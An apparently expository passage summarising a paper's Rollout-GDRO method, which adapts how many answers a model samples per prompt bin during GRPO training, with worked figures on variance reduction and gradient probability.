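Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model writes to each prompt, without changing the prompts or their multipliers. This number is a third quantity that training can adapt, alongside s and the loss weights. Each bin gets 2 to 12 answers per prompt, with the average held at 4. A separate EXP3-type learner for each bin estimates which numbers of answers work best, and a penalty per answer limits the total by rising when it exceeds the budget.

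The paper shows that variance is lowest when the number of answers in bin b is proportional to √v_b, where v_b measures how much a gradient based on one answer varies in that bin. If two equally large bins have v = 9 and v = 1, the best split of an average of 4 is 6 answers in the first and 2 in the second. This lowers the variance by 20% compared with 4 in each. Rollout-GDRO does not apply this rule directly, since its learners respond to the observed GRPO loss. By the paper's estimate, the learners' choices still reduced a measure of the standard error by 23% to 37%.

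The paper also reports that rare prompts received up to ten times as many answers as under a uniform budget, but its own limits allow at most three times as many (12 instead of 4).

Extra answers can also make a prompt more likely to produce a gradient. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of no gradient falls from 66% with 4 answers to 28% with 12. Changing the number of answers therefore shifts the effective mixture of groups even when s stays fixed. The shift is larger if the update averages over all answers in the batch instead of averaging within each prompt first, because a prompt with 12 answers then counts six times as much as one with 2.
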